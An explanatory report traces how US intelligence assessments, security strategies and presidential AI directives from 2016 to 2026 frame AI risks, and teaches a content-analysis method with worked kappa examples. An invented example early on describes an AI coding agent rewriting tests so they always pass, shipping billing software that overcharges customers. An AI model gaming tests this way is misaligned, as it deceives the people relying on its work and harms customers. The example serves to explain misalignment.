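# How US threat assessments and national security strategies describe risks from AI

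## The documents, their authors and their purposes

US officials regularly publish documents that set out what threatens the country and what the government plans to do about it. The intelligence agencies report on threats once a year. The president issues a national security strategy, and the Pentagon issues a defense strategy. Between strategies, the White House issues memoranda and executive orders on particular subjects. AI has appeared in these documents since at least 2016, and presidents now devote whole documents to it.

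When these officials warn of AI risks to national security, they may mean that a foreign intelligence service could use AI against Americans, or that an AI system that an American company built or the Pentagon runs could hurt Americans with no foreigner involved. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Spying, export controls and cyber defense are remedies for the first risk, and testing and engineering are remedies for the second.

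A less familiar risk arises inside an organization, without an attacker or any intent to harm. For example, a company might ask an AI coding agent to get its billing software through a set of automated tests. The agent fails to fix the fault and instead rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The company then releases the software, which overcharges thousands of customers. Researchers call this *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system pursues an aim its developers or users did not intend. Here the aim was to pass the tests rather than to make the software work. Many AI accidents are not misalignment, such as when a system does its intended job badly and misreads a blurred X-ray.

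Officials use their own terms for misalignment and related ideas, so a search for "misalignment" alone will miss the following passages. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, President Biden warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. He defined "AI safety" to include accidents and "unintended behavior" as well as malicious use. President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which defines "steerability", nearly the opposite of misalignment, as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

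A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Biden's NSM-25 defined it as a system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments, so the set of models it covers changes as the technology improves. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures only their cyber capabilities. A model that excelled at biology but was poor at hacking would be a frontier model under Biden's definition and could fall outside Trump's.

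### Assessments and directives

In an intelligence assessment, analysts state what a foreign government or group has, wants and will probably do. By convention, they don't recommend policy. A strategy sets aims, and a directive assigns tasks to officials. The wording is a good guide to the type of document. Analysts write "assess", "probably" and "likely", while a president giving orders writes "shall" and often sets a deadline in days.

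In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from her supporting office, ODNI. She gave this as a judgment about China's intentions and attached no proposal to it. In June, by contrast, Trump issued an instruction in NSPM-11, ordering the DNI to give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

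Threat assessments and strategies are less separate in practice than in principle. Gabbard told the senators that her agencies had followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. The written assessment, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), opens by praising the results of the president's border policy, which is a judgment of policy, though not a recommendation. The White House had recommended more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects as early as July 2025. If presidents ask for intelligence about foreign AI, an assessment's focus on the subject is partly a result of that request, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks that foreign AI is the greater danger.

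### The annual threat assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) comes from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community (IC). Directors were already presenting assessments of this kind before Congress required them in Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021. That section, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, requires the director to report to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses by the first Monday in February. If the committees ask, the director then testifies in public, and a closed hearing can follow for anything that would expose sources and methods. The director's office released the 2026 edition on March 18, after the deadline.

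ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepares the report with the other agencies. Congress is the formal recipient, though ODNI also writes for policymakers, soldiers, domestic law enforcement and the public. The report concentrates on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", which leaves limited room for hazards that build slowly, although ODNI allows for cases where early attention may prevent something worse. The wording of Section 617 does not confine the report to foreign threats, but limits on what intelligence agencies may do about Americans constrain its coverage of American AI.

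### The two strategies

The National Security Strategy (NSS) is the president's statement of aims. According to the Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*, the staff of the National Security Council typically compile it for the president's signature. The duty to produce it dates in its present form from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The U.S. Code's *Annual national security strategy report* requires the president to send one to Congress every year with the budget, and another within 150 days of first taking office. Presidents have largely ignored this timetable, issuing three strategies in the decade since 2016: Trump's in 2017, Biden's in 2022 and Trump's second in 2025, which came out roughly half a year after the 150-day deadline.

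In the same provision, Congress asks for the country's vital interests and goals, its commitments abroad, the planned uses of national power and an evaluation of whether the country's capabilities are adequate. It does not ask for a survey of threats, so a president can leave out a danger and still comply. According to *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017), a study by Congress's own policy analysts at the Congressional Research Service, the public versions have tended to highlight broad priorities without detailing which ranked highest or how the government would achieve each one. A mention of AI in an NSS therefore shows that the White House wanted to include the subject, but gives little indication of how high a priority it was.

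The National Defense Strategy (NDS) is the Pentagon's counterpart to the NSS and has to support the latest edition of it. The Secretary of Defense must issue an NDS every four years, and as soon as possible after a new president appoints a new secretary. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.) Its main readers are the service secretaries, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of US forces around the world, who have to act on it, and the defense committees in Congress. In his covering memo to the 2026 edition, which the advocacy group STARRS reposted in *The Department of War has released its 2026 National Defense Strategy*, Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the department to "adhere to the guidance and direction enclosed". *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington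 think tank, concludes that the document is a second statement of policy rather than a plan for implementation.

The law specifying what the National Defense Strategy (NDS) must contain affects which AI risks it has to cover. In the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, as it stood in late 2024, Congress asked for the most critical threats "posed by state or non-state actors". A misaligned model in a Pentagon network is neither in any ordinary sense, so the secretary has no clear duty to mention it there. Congress did include one danger that needs no enemy, namely threats to the "resilience" of military bases, which chiefly means their ability to withstand extreme weather. It could also require the NDS to cover AI hazards that involve no enemy, but had not done so by then.

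### Memoranda, executive orders and the action plan

A presidential national security memorandum is an instruction from the president to senior officials. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen of them. No statute generally calls for these memoranda, and presidents issue them under their constitutional authority to run the executive branch. A particular memorandum may also respond to a specific requirement, as NSM-25 did when Biden issued it because his October 2023 executive order on AI had called for it. The labels change between administrations, and the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps a public collection of these directives, notes that Trump restarted the numbering in his second term, so identifying an NSPM requires the year as well as the number.

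Executive orders have much the same legal basis. No statute gives the president a general power to issue them, and lawyers accept the authority as inherent in the office (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that orders and directives have equal force, in an opinion cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013). The practical difference is that the government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, its daily official journal, whereas many national security directives stay secret for years or decades (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Directives*, 2019).

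Executive orders and national security memoranda are useful for setting officials deadlines. In Executive Order 14409, for example, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models before their wider release. Neither instrument can supply money that Congress has not appropriated. Both are addressed to officials, so they affect private AI developers mostly through agencies' purchasing, testing and enforcement. A president can also rescind them at will, as Trump did with NSM-25 after about nineteen months.

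The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is somewhere between a strategy and a directive. Trump had called for it in Executive Order 14179 that January, and his advisers on science, AI and national security were responsible for drafting it. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists largely of "recommended policy actions", many with a lead agency attached. One proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, host meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to compare what they have learned about evaluating AI. That is more specific than anything one expects from an NSS, but it is still a recommendation. An agency needs an order, a budget line or its own legal authority before it must act, so it is useful to check whether each item later became an obligation.

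### The classified part of the record

Most of these documents have a classified version or annex, so the public text is only part of what the government has written. The rules vary a good deal:

- **ATA.** Congress requires an unclassified report and allows a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The National Intelligence Council also offers policymakers more in a classified setting.
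- **NSS.** Since an amendment in 2019, Congress requires the report itself in classified form. The U.S. Code makes the unclassified summary optional, so the public may be reading the part that the president did not have to write.
- **NDS.** The Pentagon owes the committees a classified and an unclassified version, and under the U.S. Code the unclassified one may not be a mere summary. CSIS nonetheless describes the public text as a summary of something longer, and could not establish whether a classified 2026 version exists.
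- **Memoranda.** Biden attached a classified annex to NSM-25. Trump promised one for NSPM-11 within 90 days, which meant by early September 2026.

The Department of Defense's *Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance* (2025) replaced Biden's defense strategy as soon as it was issued that spring. It remained in force for about ten months, until the new National Defense Strategy appeared. Only a redacted version is public, with legal exemption codes in place of the removed passages.

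Biden stated that the classified annex to NSM-25 dealt, among other things, with countering adversaries' use of AI. The public text therefore devotes a smaller share to foreign AI than the full memorandum does, which can skew a reading based on it alone. It is not known whether omitting the other classified material has the same effect.

### The documents from 2016 to 2026

Dates are those of issue or release. "Pentagon" stands for the Department of Defense under either of its names.

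| Date | Document | Issued by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019, yearly | Worldwide Threat Assessment, forerunner of the ATA | DNI | Assessment |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | President Trump | Strategy |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy | Pentagon | Strategy |
| 2021 to 2025, yearly (no public edition in 2020) | Annual Threat Assessment | DNI | Assessment |
| October 2022 | National Security Strategy | President Biden | Strategy |
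| October 2022 | National Defense Strategy | Pentagon | Strategy |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (since rescinded) | President Biden | Directive |
| October 24, 2024 | NSM-25 (rescinded June 2026) | President Biden | Directive |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179, which called for the AI Action Plan | President Trump | Directive |
| March 2025 | Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance (public only in redacted form) | Pentagon | Directive |
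| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House | Recommendations |
| December 2025 (dated November) | National Security Strategy | President Trump | Strategy |
| January 23, 2026 | National Defense Strategy | Pentagon | Strategy |
| March 18, 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | DNI | Assessment |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | President Trump | Directive |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump | Directive |

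## How to classify and count what a document says about AI

Two people can read the same strategy and disagree about how much of it concerns AI accidents, especially if one of them expects to find the topic there. *Content analysis* is a method for settling such disagreements. Readers, called *coders*, sort passages into a small set of categories under written rules, which is called *coding*, and then count the passages in each category. Krippendorff's *Content Analysis* is a standard textbook. GAO, Congress's audit office, wrote a shorter guide for its own staff, also titled *Content Analysis* (1996). Its main example is an inquiry into whether officials had censored *Stars and Stripes*, the US military newspaper.

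For AI in security documents, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find every sentence about AI.
2. If the sentence describes a harm, ask whether the harm requires a hostile actor.
3. Ask who built or runs the AI system: Americans, foreigners, or unstated.
4. Assign one label.

### Finding the sentences

A search for only "AI" and "artificial intelligence" can miss relevant passages, because officials also write "machine learning", "autonomous systems", "algorithms", "language models" and "frontier models". Documents issued since late September 2026 also require a search for "super intelligence" and "SI", because Trump ordered agencies to adopt those terms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Searches will also return false matches. "Autonomous" matches "Tibet Autonomous Region", and "AI" matches "aid" and "maintain" unless the search is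 case-sensitive or limited to whole words.

The coder then reads the paragraph around each hit, because a relevant sentence, such as "These systems may fail without warning", may contain none of the search terms. For doubtful cases, the coder can use the federal legal definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to pursue objectives that people have set. This includes a drone that picks its own route but not one that a pilot steers by radio.

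### Asking about the enemy and the builder

In step 2, the coder removes any hostile actor from the sentence and asks whether the harm could still happen. If it could, the harm doesn't require a hostile actor, even if the sentence mentions China. If the sentence describes no harm, the coder goes straight to step 3.

In step 3 the coder records "American" if the sentence or its paragraph shows that Americans built or run the system, even when somebody else misuses it. For a sentence like "AI can behave unpredictably", the coder records "unstated" rather than guessing. Coders will use "unstated" often, so the count of own-system hazards (harms without an enemy, from AI that Americans built or use) is usually a range. A document with four hazard sentences about American systems and seven about systems of unstated origin has between four and eleven own-system hazards.

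### Assigning the label

All the example sentences in this table are invented.

| Label | When it applies | Invented example | Builder or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's tool | The harm requires a hostile state, group or person | "Foreign spies are using language models to send American engineers fake job offers." | Foreign |
| Race | The United States must lead in AI, or would suffer by falling behind | "America must have more computing power than any competitor." | American |
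| American instrument | US forces or agencies use AI to do their work | "The Navy will use machine learning to predict engine failures." | American |
| Hazard without an enemy | AI could cause harm though nobody hostile uses it | "An autonomous Army truck could misread a flooded road and drive into the river." | American |
| Neutral description | None of the above | "Researchers published more papers on AI last year than the year before." | Unstated |

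GAO requires categories to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so each passage must fit exactly one. Two rules achieve that here. First, harm takes priority, so a sentence that describes both a useful system and an accident it might cause counts as "hazard". Second, a sentence counts as "race" if the only harm it describes is a rival being ahead. The invented sentence "If China leads in AI, Americans will be less safe" is "race" because it doesn't describe China doing anything in particular with the technology. If it went on to describe Chinese forces using AI to disable American satellites, it would count as "rival's tool".

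The "neutral description" label also covers sentences that fit none of the other labels, much as GAO's staff used an "other" category for newspaper stories outside their four chosen topics. Some of these sentences will not be neutral in tone, such as one that praises AI for creating jobs.

The hazard label covers more than misalignment. It also includes harms to privacy from an agency's own software. To count misalignment separately, a reader needs to mark the sentences about it during the first reading because, according to GAO, evaluators can merge categories after coding but cannot split them.

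Columbia Public Health's guide *Content Analysis* has researchers decide at the start whether coders may add categories as they go. A closed list is better here because the purpose is to compare documents written ten years apart. But coders may then overlook something new, so it is sensible to reread the neutral sentences at the end to see whether they have anything in common.

### Three borderline cases

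The invented sentence "A criminal gang used an American company's chatbot to write the software that shut down a county hospital" is labeled "rival's tool" because the shutdown would not have happened without the gang, although a gang is not a rival in the usual sense. The builder is recorded as American, which matters because the company might have prevented the attack by testing its chatbot or making it refuse such requests. A count of labels alone would group this sentence with warnings about Chinese military AI, even though the remedies are quite different. A sentence about a foreign agent who corrupts the data used to train a Pentagon model is treated the same way, because the harm still requires an enemy, even though AI is more the target than the weapon.

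This invented sentence is labeled *hazard without an enemy*, with an American builder: "In its hurry to beat China, an American company could release a model that its own engineers cannot shut down." China is the company's reason for rushing, but no Chinese official has to do anything for the harm to occur. Some coders will choose *race* because of the first half, but the sentence warns against hurrying and does not urge the country to lead.

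The invented sentence *"Army analysts will check every target that the AI system proposes before any strike"* implies that the system could be wrong but describes no harm, so a strict rule labels it "American instrument". This rule probably understates officials' concern about accidents, particularly in directives, where a president may order a safeguard without describing the accident it is meant to prevent. A looser rule would count every safeguard as a hazard, including routine paperwork. The strict rule is easier to apply consistently, and if the coder also writes "safeguard" beside the label, readers who prefer the looser rule can count those sentences as hazards.

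### Choosing what to count

The *recording unit* is the portion of text that receives a label. GAO lists six in common use: the word, the word sense (which separates the meanings of a word such as "bank"), the sentence, the paragraph, the theme and the whole text. The same document can give different results under different units, so readers need to know the unit before they can interpret a published count.

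Words are the easiest unit to count, because everyone agrees where a word begins and ends and a computer can count them. But a single word does not show who is hostile to whom. A theme, meaning a single assertion that may span several sentences, comes closest to what a reader wants to know, though coders often disagree about where a theme starts and stops. Paragraphs tend to contain several ideas, and GAO considers the coding of whole texts almost always unreliable.

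The sentence is a good compromise as the unit for counting what threat assessments and strategies say about AI. It has clear boundaries and is usually long enough to show whether an enemy is involved. Its main weakness is that one idea spread over three sentences counts three times.

Counting sentences is especially misleading in long directives. A president might order the Energy Department to test AI models for nuclear risks, then use nine more sentences to name the officials responsible, the deadlines and the committees that will receive reports. A sentence count would give that instruction ten times the weight of one stated in a single sentence. For long directives, it is better to count each policy heading or numbered subsection once. The coder labels each by its main instruction and notes any other labels that apply to the text under it.

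In a study of women in the military, GAO similarly recorded whether each focus group voiced any positive or negative view of women's job performance, not how often. This method stops a talkative group, or a wordy subsection, from dominating the result, but it counts a passing remark the same as a long discussion.

### Dividing by length

Longer documents tend to mention any topic more often, so raw counts mostly reflect length. In the *Stars and Stripes* inquiry, GAO counted 33 stories about the Iran-Contra affair among the Pacific edition's 136 stories on the topics compared, and 45 among the European edition's 258. Iran-Contra therefore made up about 24 percent of the Pacific total and 17 percent of the European total. The raw counts alone would suggest that the European editors gave it more attention.

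With government documents there are two sensible divisors, and they can point in opposite directions. Take an invented strategy of 20,000 words and an invented memorandum of 5,000 words:

| | Strategy | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard sentences | 10 | 5 |
| All sentences about AI | 100 | 125 |
| Hazard sentences per 10,000 words | 5 | 10 |
| Hazard sentences as a share of AI sentences | 10% | 4% |

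The memorandum has twice as many hazard sentences for its length as the strategy because it is almost entirely about AI, but the strategy's sentences about AI are more than twice as likely to discuss a hazard. The rate per 10,000 words is the better measure of how much space a hazard gets among all the country's problems. The share of AI sentences that discuss a hazard is more useful for seeing how officials think about AI in particular, and it is the only fair way to compare a general strategy with a directive devoted to AI.

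Before calculating percentages, the coder should exclude the cover, table of contents, endnotes and signature pages from every document. When the numbers are small, the coder should report the raw counts next to the percentages. Going from one hazard sentence to two is a 100 percent increase, but a single drafter could have added the extra sentence.

### Keyword counts and hand coding

A keyword count is cheap, and anyone who runs the same search on the same file will get the same number. This makes it suitable for a first look at many documents, or for finding the year in which a term first appears. Its faults come from treating words as if they had fixed meanings:

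- It misses hazards that officials describe in other words, as a search for "misalignment" misses Biden's warning in NSM-25.
- It cannot separate a threat from a plan. "Autonomous weapons" counts the same whether Russia or the US Air Force owns them.
- It ignores negation. "We have seen no use of AI in these attacks" (invented) adds one to the total for AI attacks.
- It is sensitive to fashion. If officials stop writing "machine learning" and start writing "AI", the count for "AI" goes up with no change in what worries them.

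Hand coding deals with most of these problems, but people get tired and skip sentences, and their expectations can bias them. A coder who believes the government neglects accidents may code every mention of testing as being about accidents, or none of them. Hand coding is also slow. In one evaluation of foreign aid that GAO describes, coding 280 interviews took about four person-weeks even with software, in addition to several days to develop the codes and two days to train the coders.

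Researchers usually combine the two methods, using keywords to find passages and people to label them. The search can miss relevant passages that contain none of the keywords. To estimate how many it missed, a coder can read a random sample of pages that produced no hits. If twenty such pages contain three sentences about AI, the search list needs more terms.

GAO wrote in 1996 that computer programs could not automatically classify sentences, but a language model can now label every sentence in a long strategy at little cost. Grimmer and Stewart wrote in *Text as Data* (2013) that automated methods make large collections of political text affordable to study but are "no substitute for careful thought". It is best to treat the model as one more coder. People label a sample without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher then compares the two sets of labels.

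Human coders need written instructions too. GAO recommends a coding manual, practice sessions and a trial run. In one study its guide describes, coders rated how far aid projects had met their objectives. They were inconsistent when the scale was defined in short phrases, and defining it in percentages helped only in part. They became consistent enough when the scale used both, though the extra practice probably helped. The equivalent for the five labels here is to give each one a rule and several example sentences, including borderline ones.

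### Checking that two coders agree

The counts mean little if a second person, working alone from the same manual, would have chosen different labels. To check this, two people code the same passages independently and compare their labels. Researchers call the level of consistency between them *inter-coder agreement*.

In an invented example, two coders read 40 passages about AI and decide whether each one describes a hazard without an enemy.

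| | Coder B: hazard | Coder B: not a hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: hazard | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Coder A: not a hazard | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 40 |

They agree on 6 + 28 = 34 passages out of 40, so the observed agreement is 0.85. That looks good, but they would have agreed on many passages by luck. Each coder said "hazard" 9 times in 40, or 22.5 percent of the time, and "not a hazard" 77.5 percent of the time. If both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, the chance of agreement on any passage would have been:

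(0.225 × 0.225) + (0.775 × 0.775) ≈ 0.65

*Cohen's kappa* is a measure of how far the coders got beyond that level, as a fraction of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These coders scored 0.57, a little over halfway between the two. The table shows that each coder marked nine passages as hazards, but they agreed on only 6 of the 12 passages that at least one of them marked. If a later document of the same length had 11 hazards, that would be weak evidence that officials had become more worried.

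Raw agreement is most misleading when a category is rare, and hazards without an enemy may well be rare in a document mainly about foreign threats. Suppose only 2 of the 40 passages describe a hazard. A coder who labels all 40 "not a hazard" without reading them will agree with a careful coder on 38, for a raw agreement of 0.95. Chance agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0, which correctly shows that the coders agree no more than they would by chance.

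Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose both coders say yes to 1 passage and no to 35, and disagree on the other 4, with each coder alone saying yes to 2. Agreement is higher than in the first example, at 0.90, but kappa falls to about 0.28. This is why GAO does not accept raw agreement as a measure of reliability. In its worked example, two coders agree on 6 passages out of 10, which gives a kappa of only 0.09.

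Researchers disagree about how to interpret kappa, and there is no universal threshold for acceptable agreement. When a category is rare, changing the label on one or two passages can change kappa a lot, so it is wise to publish the whole table with it. Kappa for the hazard label should also be reported separately from kappa for all five labels together. Coders may find the race and American instrument labels easy to apply, which could make the overall figure look acceptable even if they were guessing about hazards.

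If kappa is low, the coders review the passages they disagreed on, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and try again on new passages. Even a high kappa does not prove that the labels are right. If coders followed a rule to label every mention of China "rival's tool", their agreement would be excellent but the count would be wrong. GAO points out that errors shared by all the coders are harder to detect than inconsistency, since there is no list of true labels to compare with. The best protection is to publish the manual and the labeled sentences so that readers can check any label they doubt.

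## AI in the annual threat assessments, 2016 to 2025

The Director of National Intelligence's 2016 threat assessment described AI mostly as a technology that could fail or that an attacker could fool. The 2025 assessment described it only as a technology that China and Russia were developing and using. These assessments are the intelligence agencies' main public list of threats, so the change affects which AI risks members of Congress hear about from the agencies.

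### 2016: systems that fail or can be fooled

James Clapper, President Obama's DNI, dealt with AI on the first page of the 2016 statement, straight after internet-connected devices. Clapper (2016), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, distinguished "narrow" systems, which do one kind of task such as recognizing speech, from "general" ones, which would reproduce many aspects of human thinking and were "perhaps still decades away". He then listed what wider use of AI could bring:

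- more vulnerability to cyberattack
- difficulty in working out who was responsible for an action
- better foreign weapons and intelligence systems
- accidents, and disputes over who is liable for them
- unemployment

Only the item on weapons and intelligence systems is specifically about foreign states using AI. Accidents and unemployment need no enemy at all.

Clapper was most specific about the danger of letting machines make decisions. He wrote that false data and "unanticipated algorithm behaviors" had already caused large swings in the stock market because so much trading was automatic. He named no episode, but the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, fits the description. A trading program can behave in unforeseen ways even when no enemy has planted false data. This is the closest Clapper came to describing misalignment,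 though a program that reacts badly to a falling market may simply be doing its intended job poorly.

He also warned that people could deceive AI systems in ways that would be "difficult to anticipate or quickly understand", which could help them damage critical infrastructure or national security networks. For instance, an attacker might feed false temperature readings to an automated power station until it shut down a healthy generator. He added that using AI in public utilities and health care would worsen the effects of hackers altering data instead of stealing it.

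Clapper said little about rivals when he discussed AI. He noted that the United States led the world in AI research and that research by foreign states was growing, but he didn't mention AI when he went through the cyber threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea one by one. According to Intelligence Community News' *DNI Clapper presents IC Worldwide Threat Assessment*, he told senators in his spoken remarks that AI would let computers make "autonomous decisions about data and physical systems" and could disrupt labor markets, but he named no foreign country in that passage.

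### 2017 to 2023: adversaries and a "global race"

Dan Coats, the first DNI of the Trump administration, presented the next three statements. In 2016, technology had shared a chapter with cyber threats. The 2017 table of contents, reproduced in *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence* (Erickson, 2017), gives "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies" its own heading. A news report on the 2017 statement, *AI, IoT and the end of Moore's Law*, opened with the fear that enemies would use AI to build better weapons. This is weak evidence that the concerns in the statements had changed, because Clapper had also listed advances in foreign weapons, and a reporter is more likely to lead with enemy weapons than with legal liability.

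Coats's statements still included concerns that did not involve an adversary. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* summarizes one of his statements, probably the 2018 edition. In that statement, Coats wrote that emerging technologies could disrupt labor markets and alter health, energy and transportation systems, and he expected regulation to lag behind. He also expected adversaries to find it easier to develop weapons that strike "farther, faster, and harder". This mix of concerns resembles Clapper's, although the summary does not show how much space each concern received.

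By January 2019 Coats was describing AI as a competition. In a statement quoted in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019), he judged that "the global race to develop artificial intelligence" was likely to speed up the development of very capable systems for particular uses, with consequences for national security. i360Gov's *AI, Deepfakes and the Other Tech Threats That Vex Intel Leaders* reports that he told the Senate hearing that AI, deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) and other new technologies would change the American way of life, but that "adversaries are investing" in them too. These quotations are too short to show whether the statement still discussed accidents.

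After the gap in 2020, ODNI published the next three editions under Avril Haines, President Biden's DNI. The 2023 edition is the best place to start tracing when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) entered these reports, because it came out a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### 2024: AI's "industrial age"

In the 2024 edition, ODNI gave new technology its own section, "Disruptive Technology", and also mentioned AI in the foreword and the chapters on China and Russia. In the edition's best-known line, ODNI wrote that advances were "moving AI into its industrial age". It did not define the phrase, which presumably means that AI was moving out of the laboratory into large-scale production and use, since the same sentence predicts potentially huge economic effects for "both winners and followers".

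That sentence also contains the edition's most alarming claim about AI, a list of "unintended consequences" that runs from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-written computer viruses and new chemical weapons. ODNI did not return to the link between AI and chemical weapons, even two pages later, where it discussed Syria's chlorine and sarin attacks and the targeted killings by North Korea and Russia. The closest thing to an explanation is a passage on how machine-learning models save laboratory work by predicting how a potential drug will behave in the body. A chemist could use similar predictions to look for poisons, but ODNI did not make that connection. The brief mention of chemical weapons shows that analysts had the danger in mind, but ODNI did not say who might use AI to develop them, how soon, or how likely it thought this was.

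ODNI reported much more on propaganda. It wrote that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence campaigns, and that Russia might use the technology to reach Western audiences. It said Russia was already making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts with them, and that people in war zones and unstable countries could be among the most valuable targets.

In her March testimony, *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, Haines (2024) explained that foreign propagandists could now use AI to produce believable false content in languages they had not mastered. She thought the danger especially serious in a year with more than 60 elections around the world. She otherwise mentioned AI only as one of the technologies President Xi was counting on to raise China's productivity, and said he worried that the United States could interfere.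 She did not mention chemical weapons or accidents.

ODNI expected governments to use generative AI for "transnational repression", which means pursuing critics who have moved abroad, including to the United States. It said at least 74 countries had contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. With that many buyers, the warning almost certainly covers friendly governments as well as the usual adversaries.

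ODNI reported that China's armed forces were researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. China was also expanding its use of AI in intelligence work.

One sentence in the 2024 edition clearly describes a risk that does not depend on an adversary. ODNI wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that companies and governments were struggling to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics. This could apply to American companies as easily as foreign ones. The edition does not include Clapper's worry that the systems themselves might go wrong.

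### 2025: China and Russia only

ODNI reorganized the report in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. The new version begins with drug cartels, terrorists and other criminals, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and ends with how those four countries cooperate. AI appears only in the chapters on China and Russia.

The main judgment is that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI was less sure about military uses, writing that the Chinese armed forces "probably" plan to use large language models for deception, fake news and imitating people online, and to support networks used in attacks. The 2030 date had been public since 2017, when China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by that year. The newer information was that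 Chinese developers were releasing a large number of generative models, and that pro-China groups had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments among Americans about drugs, immigration and abortion.

On Russia, ODNI described "nascent" uses of AI on and off the battlefield, including in equipment for stopping drones in Ukraine. It expected this experience to improve Russian tactics in any future war with the United States or its NATO allies. It also reported that Russia was making highly capable deepfakes to spread misinformation, conduct influence operations and stoke fear. Defense One (2026), a news site covering the military, wrote that the 2025 report had noted the deepfakes without describing their intent or consequences, but the report did describe their intent. Defense One also called Russia's battlefield use of AI "pioneering", which is considerably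 stronger than "nascent".

Much of the 2024 material on AI had gone:

- the "Disruptive Technology" section, including the "industrial age" line
- AI-designed chemical weapons and AI-written computer viruses
- the use of generative AI against dissidents abroad
- the difficulty of shaping norms on privacy and civil liberties

Passages that named a rival were kept more often. In 2024, ODNI wrote that Chinese firms were "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. It kept that sentence word for word in 2025 and moved it to the China chapter.

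### Counting the AI sentences

The table shows how the five labels apply to every sentence about AI in the 2016, 2024 and 2025 reports, and in Haines's 2024 testimony for comparison. It does not cover the 2017 to 2019 or 2021 to 2023 editions, or the other directors' testimony. The 2016 column stops at the section on Iraq, so it leaves out the last regional pages.

| | 2016 report | 2024 report | 2025 report | Haines's 2024 testimony |
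|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's tool | 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| American instrument | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard without an enemy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral description | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **All sentences about AI** | **9** | **20** | **14** | **3** |
| Sentences about weaknesses of AI systems (any label) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest change is in the last row. Two-thirds of Clapper's 2016 sentences about AI concerned how AI systems could fail or be attacked, and no sentence in ODNI's 2024 or 2025 reports did. The "rival's tool" row doesn't show this change because its label covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use it. AI is the target in all four of the 2016 sentences with that label, while all nineteen from 2024 and 2025 describe someone who is using AI, or might use it, to do harm.

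The hazard row falls from two in 2016 to one in 2024 and zero in 2025, but this decline depends on how two sentences are coded. Clapper's 2016 list of consequences mixes accidents with foreign weapons. It counts as a hazard here because the accidents could happen without any foreign involvement, but another coder might disagree. In the 2024 "industrial age" sentence, ODNI called the consequences "unintended", but chemical weapons are made deliberately, so the table lists it under "rival's tool". A coder who decided both cases the other way would get one hazard in 2016, two in 2024 and none in 2025. The absence of hazards in 2025 is therefore more reliable than any trend before it. None of the hazard sentences specifies who built the system, so the number of own-system hazards is between zero and two in 2016 and between zero and one in 2024.

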